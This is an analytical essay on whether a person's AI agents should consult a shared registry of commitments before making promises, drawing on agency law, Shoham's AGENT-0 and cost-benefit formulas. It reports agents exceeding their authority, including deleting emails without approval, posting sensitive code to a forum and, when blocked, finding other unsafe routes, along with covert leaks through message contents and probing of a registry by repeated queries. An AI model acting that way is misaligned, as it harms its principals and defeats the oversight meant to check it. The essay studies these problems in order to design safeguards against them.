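If the work agent had checked for earlier sales before it sold Ana's bicycle to the courier, she would have had no conflict to resolve. But checks take time, block some good deals and can spread private facts among her agents. On balance, an agent should place a hold before every promise, and should ask Ana first only when a conflict would be expensive.

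### The case for a duty

Ana bears the loss when her agents' promises clash. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets people act through agents but doesn't let them escape the consequences of that choice. Ana can't pass the loss on to the software either, because an AI agent has no assets to pay a court judgment, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a 2026 Stanford policy brief.

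The counterparty also benefits from the check. Once the publisher has an offer for Thursday at 3 pm, it may turn down other dates. The publisher can't check for a conflict itself because Ana's registry is private, but her agent can do so in a fraction of a second.

A human agent would have to check, because agency law calls for reasonable care. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement also requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions. The human assistant who sold the bicycle a second time probably still had actual authority to sell it, because nothing could have revealed the first sale. An assistant who had a shared record of sales and didn't check it would have a much weaker excuse.

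These duties don't automatically apply to software, which the law treats as a tool. Genasci Smith and colleagues call agency law "a template for what the duty should look like" and say legislation would have to place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. Their concern is loyalty, which an AI travel agent might breach by booking a more expensive hotel that belongs to its developer's partner, but a duty to check existing obligations could fall on the same companies. If Ana's agents come from three companies, each company can make its agent consult a registry, but only Ana can provide a registry that covers all three agents.

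### An early version of the rule

Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, made consistent promises part of what it means to be an agent. The paper proposes designing programs in terms of beliefs, capabilities and obligations. Write OBL(t, a, b, φ) for "at time t, agent a owes it to agent b that φ is true". The condition is then that, for any time t and agent a,

{φ : OBL(t, a, b, φ) for some b} is consistent.

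The words "for some b" put the agent's obligations to all creditors into one set. Ana's promises to the publisher and the studio are each consistent alone but inconsistent together. Shoham also assumes that agents know all their own obligations and commit only to what they believe they can do.

In one of the paper's examples, a welding robot has promised to weld ten car bodies for a worker called Alfred that day. At 12:15, with six still to do, his colleague Brenda asks for four more. The robot declines because the request conflicts with its promise to Alfred. Brenda asks Alfred to release the robot, and he refuses. The plant's coordinating program then orders the robot to weld two of Brenda's cars first, and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. In another example, an airline's booking program needs a supervisor's permission to put a passenger on two clashing flights, and the supervisor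 refuses.

Shoham also built a simple programming language, AGENT-0. Its interpreter, the software that runs the agents' programs, is supposed to check for contradictory earlier commitments so that programmers don't have to. But the published algorithm only tests whether the agent is capable of an action and whether it has already promised not to do it. In the sample airline program, the programmer has to write the test for a clashing booking. Somebody would likewise have to specify that Ana can't attend two meetings at once.

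The larger gap is that each agent has its own list of commitments. Ana's three agents could all satisfy Shoham's condition while their promises clash, because the calendar agent's list doesn't include what the work agent promised. Shoham concentrates on a single agent, but suggests that a group could itself count as an agent with "common commitments", a term the paper leaves undefined. Shoham could assume that an agent knows its obligations, but Ana's agents need a registry of every promise that any of them has made.

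### Delays, interruptions and false alarms

Checking does slow agents down, mostly because they have to react when a step is blocked. The check itself is quick. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, puts rule-based blocking at milliseconds per rule. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested software that blocks a rule-breaking step and warns the model, and found that it added about six tool calls for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about ten for Gemma-4-26B. That is still far less work than finding a second bicycle after promising the same one to two people.

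Ana doesn't need to see a check that finds no conflict, and interrupting her for every check would be a nuisance. If Thursday is taken, the agent can usually offer Friday without asking her. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to get a user's consent for certain high-stakes actions, but not for every action, because asking every time would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends explicit approval before irreversible or high-value transactions.

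False alarms are a stronger objection. Kim and colleagues found with PACE that models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and fixed rules can make the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues cite a test by Katsaros in which generic rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

How much a check helps depends a good deal on the rule it enforces. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four fixed checks on a simulated airline help desk. The booking software would carry out any well-formed command, even one the airline's written policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. In 78% of failures with gpt-4o-mini, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error. The checks compared each command with the current records before it ran. They raised that model's share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials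 found almost the same gain. For gpt-5.2 the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

Nearly all the improvement came from one check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another was right in only 5% of its blocks. If Ana had a rule like that, 19 of every 20 blocks would stop a good deal, so she should log how often each rule is right. An exact rule such as "this hour is taken" will seldom be wrong if the registry is up to date. A judgement about whether two companies compete will often be wrong, so the agent should ask a question rather than refuse the deal.

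### Principals who overbook on purpose

In Singh's example, an airline deliberately sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. Shoham's condition would forbid that, and it would also stop Ana from accepting 45 hours of work in a 40-hour week, even though one client usually cancels.

However, an agent that has to check existing obligations may still be allowed to overcommit its principal. An airline that oversells on purpose has to count its tickets more carefully than one that doesn't, so that it can stop at 120 and set aside enough for compensation. Similarly, Ana's runtime could accept up to 45 hours of work and refuse anything beyond that.

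Under § 8.06 of the Restatement, an agent may do something that would otherwise be disloyal if the principal consents after hearing the material facts. The consent can cover one act or a type of act. Ana could give her agents permission to double-book in the same way, though the section isn't about authority or conflicting promises. She might allow it for informal coffees but never for printing deadlines. Her consent doesn't bind the people she deals with, so she would still owe amends to anyone she let down.

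### The medical appointment

Suppose Ana has a hospital appointment on Thursday at 3 pm, and her purchasing agent wants to book a delivery that she must sign for. The agent needs a record that the hour is taken, but not the reason. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many parts of a person's life can infer facts about their health from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. The purchasing agent also communicates with shops often, and might reveal private details to them.

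*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents with different owners, judges a disclosure by its context, its recipient and the task, not by whether the fact is secret from everyone. By that standard, the calendar agent may know about the hospital but the purchasing agent shouldn't, even though both serve the same person.

A registry that returns only yes or no can keep the appointment private. The agent submits the promise it wants to make, the runtime compares it with everything on record, and the agent receives "held" or "not available", without the creditor's name or a reason. It can also check whether $300 is available without seeing the balance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends something similar between organisations, where an agent can certify that it has sufficient funds without revealing how much. For the exclusivity clause, a separate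 checker could read Ana's contracts and return only its verdict.

A bare "no" is not very helpful, and the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested retried far less often when told which condition had failed. The registry could return "that hour is taken, but Friday at 10 is free", which helps the agent without mentioning the hospital.

Repeated questions can reveal much of the information hidden in the registry. Forty questions, one for each hour, would show when Ana is booked during her working week, and an hour blocked every third Thursday might suggest a course of medical treatment. Her balance, say $330, is even easier to find.

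| Question | Answer | Possible balance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | $0 to $1,000 |
| Is $500 available? | No | $0 to $499 |
| Is $250 available? | Yes | $250 to $499 |
| Is $375 available? | No | $250 to $374 |

Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible balances, so ten questions can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to find any balance up to $1,000 to the dollar.

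Outgoing messages can leak secrets in much the same way. In Eberhardt and Habiba's example, an agent requests 20 hotel rooms if a secret answer is no and 21 if it is yes. Both numbers pass every range check, and the hotel learns the secret. Their design limits how many calls an agent may make, but they don't claim that it prevents inference across several exchanges.

Ana's runtime can make it harder for an agent to probe her calendar by treating every question as a request for a real hold and limiting how many holds the agent may take in a day. It can also offer the agent two or three free times so that it doesn't need to ask about others. These measures don't fully hide her calendar, because a client can propose one hour after another and the work agent has to respond. Her own agents have no reason to pry, so the limits matter mainly when hidden instructions have taken control of one of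 them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a new promise conflicts with an earlier one, and L the extra cost of finding that out after making the promise. Let m be the share of conflicts that the check would miss, and k the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, Ana pays k and still loses mpL on average. She should therefore check when k + mpL < pL, which is the same as

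pL(1 − m) > k.

An agent is about to order $20 of printer paper. If there is a 2% chance that another agent has already bought some, and the second pack would be a complete waste, the expected loss is 0.02 × $20 = $0.40. A lookup that costs one cent and misses 30% of conflicts saves $0.28 on average, so it is worth doing. Asking Ana might miss only 5% and save $0.38, but if it takes a minute of her time, at $60 an hour, it costs $1, which is more than it saves.

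Suppose a client offers Ana a one-year contract that has a 5% chance of conflicting with an existing obligation, and a conflict would cost her $10,000. Her expected loss is $500. If she spends half an hour checking, and the check catches 95% of conflicts, she reduces that expected loss by $475 for $30 of her time.

The rule says whether a check is better than nothing, but Ana also has to choose between checks. There are four levels:

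- **No check.** The agent promises at once.
- **A lookup.** The agent reads the registry first, but it misses unrecorded obligations and can still lose a race to another agent.
- **A hold.** The runtime also reserves the hour or money, which prevents the race. It still misses unrecorded obligations.
- **Ana's approval.** The runtime places a hold and then asks her. She may remember a phone call that never reached the registry.

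The table adds the cost of each check to the expected loss from the conflicts it misses. All the figures are invented.

| Level | Conflicts missed | $20 order | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | $0.40 | $500 |
| Lookup | 30% | $0.01 + $0.12 = $0.13 | $0.01 + $150 = $150.01 |
| Hold | 20% | $0.02 + $0.08 = $0.10 | $0.02 + $100 = $100.02 |
| Hold and approval | 5% | $1.02 + $0.02 = $1.04 | $30.02 + $25 = $55.02 |

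A hold is best for the paper order, and asking Ana for approval is best for the contract. Once a hold is in place, asking her catches another 15% of conflicts, which is worth 6 cents on the order and $75 on the contract. If a question takes her a minute and 2% of promises conflict, asking is worthwhile only when a conflict would cost more than about $333. She could require approval above a figure like that.

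False alarms count as part of k, and for small orders they can matter more than anything else. Suppose the paper is worth $5 more to Ana than it costs. If a lookup wrongly blocks 1% of good orders, false alarms add about 5 cents to k, and the lookup is still worthwhile. If it wrongly blocks 10%, they add about 49 cents, and she would do better not to check.

Nobody has measured p for a fleet, but a rough guess is enough when the check is cheap. With these figures, a one-cent lookup on a $20 order is worth making if more than about one order in 1,400 would conflict. L is harder to settle. As with dropped deals, it should include the counterparty's loss as well as what Ana would have to pay.

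The formula also treats each promise separately, which understates the value of a hold. If an agent skips the hold on a small job, the registry has no entry for that job, and other agents' checks will miss it. This is the best reason to require a hold for every promise, even when the formula slightly favors skipping it.

### An instruction or a barrier?

Ana could write "check the registry before you promise anything" in each agent's instructions, though agents don't always follow such instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted some without waiting.

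*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authority. The researchers, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, turned 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there. The agent posts a reply that contains sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. Each task could be completed within the agent's authority, but no software stopped the agent from exceeding it.

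The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

| Runs compared | Share in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best and worst of the 24 set-ups | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressures and malicious instructions, in matched tasks | 23.5% and 17.6% |
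| Agent asked the user before finishing, and did not ask | 14.0% and 21.6% |

More reasoning made no overall difference to whether agents overstepped. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so success at the task didn't show that an agent had stayed within its limits. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions or a tempting shortcut, than in response to a planted malicious command.

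The last row seems to support asking Ana more often, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area. But they didn't assign agents to ask, so more cautious runs may have included both more questions and fewer oversteps. The user was also a simulation that always replied and always refused to extend the agent's authority, whereas a busy person might not reply, or might agree to extend it.

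The study tested whether agents stay within their instructions, not whether their promises clash with earlier ones. It counted only the oversteps listed in advance for each task, so it may have missed others, and every task was meant to take five minutes or less. The results don't show how often Ana's agents would skip a check, but they make it hard to believe that the agents would always remember one.

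Software that blocks an action works better than a prompt that forbids it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of agents using tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. When only the prompt restricted the agents, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut the rate to between 4% and 37%, and using software to remove the other tools cut it to zero.

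Even so, a check can stop only the actions that pass through it. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, blocked models sometimes find another unsafe way to do the same thing. If the registry refuses a commitment for Thursday, the work agent might still email the studio that "Thursday should be fine". The runtime therefore has to screen outgoing messages as well as calendar entries and payments. In the design by Eberhardt and Habiba, agents can't bypass the gateway, even through administrative or recovery tools.

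Instructions are still necessary for the parts that take judgement, such as noticing that "should be fine" is a promise. Agents need both a stated rule and an up-to-date record, as the tests by Wei and colleagues showed for cancelled promises.

Ana also has to decide what happens when the check fails to run. Reddy and colleagues' checks let an action through if the checking program crashed, so that a bug couldn't stop the help desk from working. Ana might accept that for printer paper, but for a one-year contract, the runtime should send nothing until the registry is working again.
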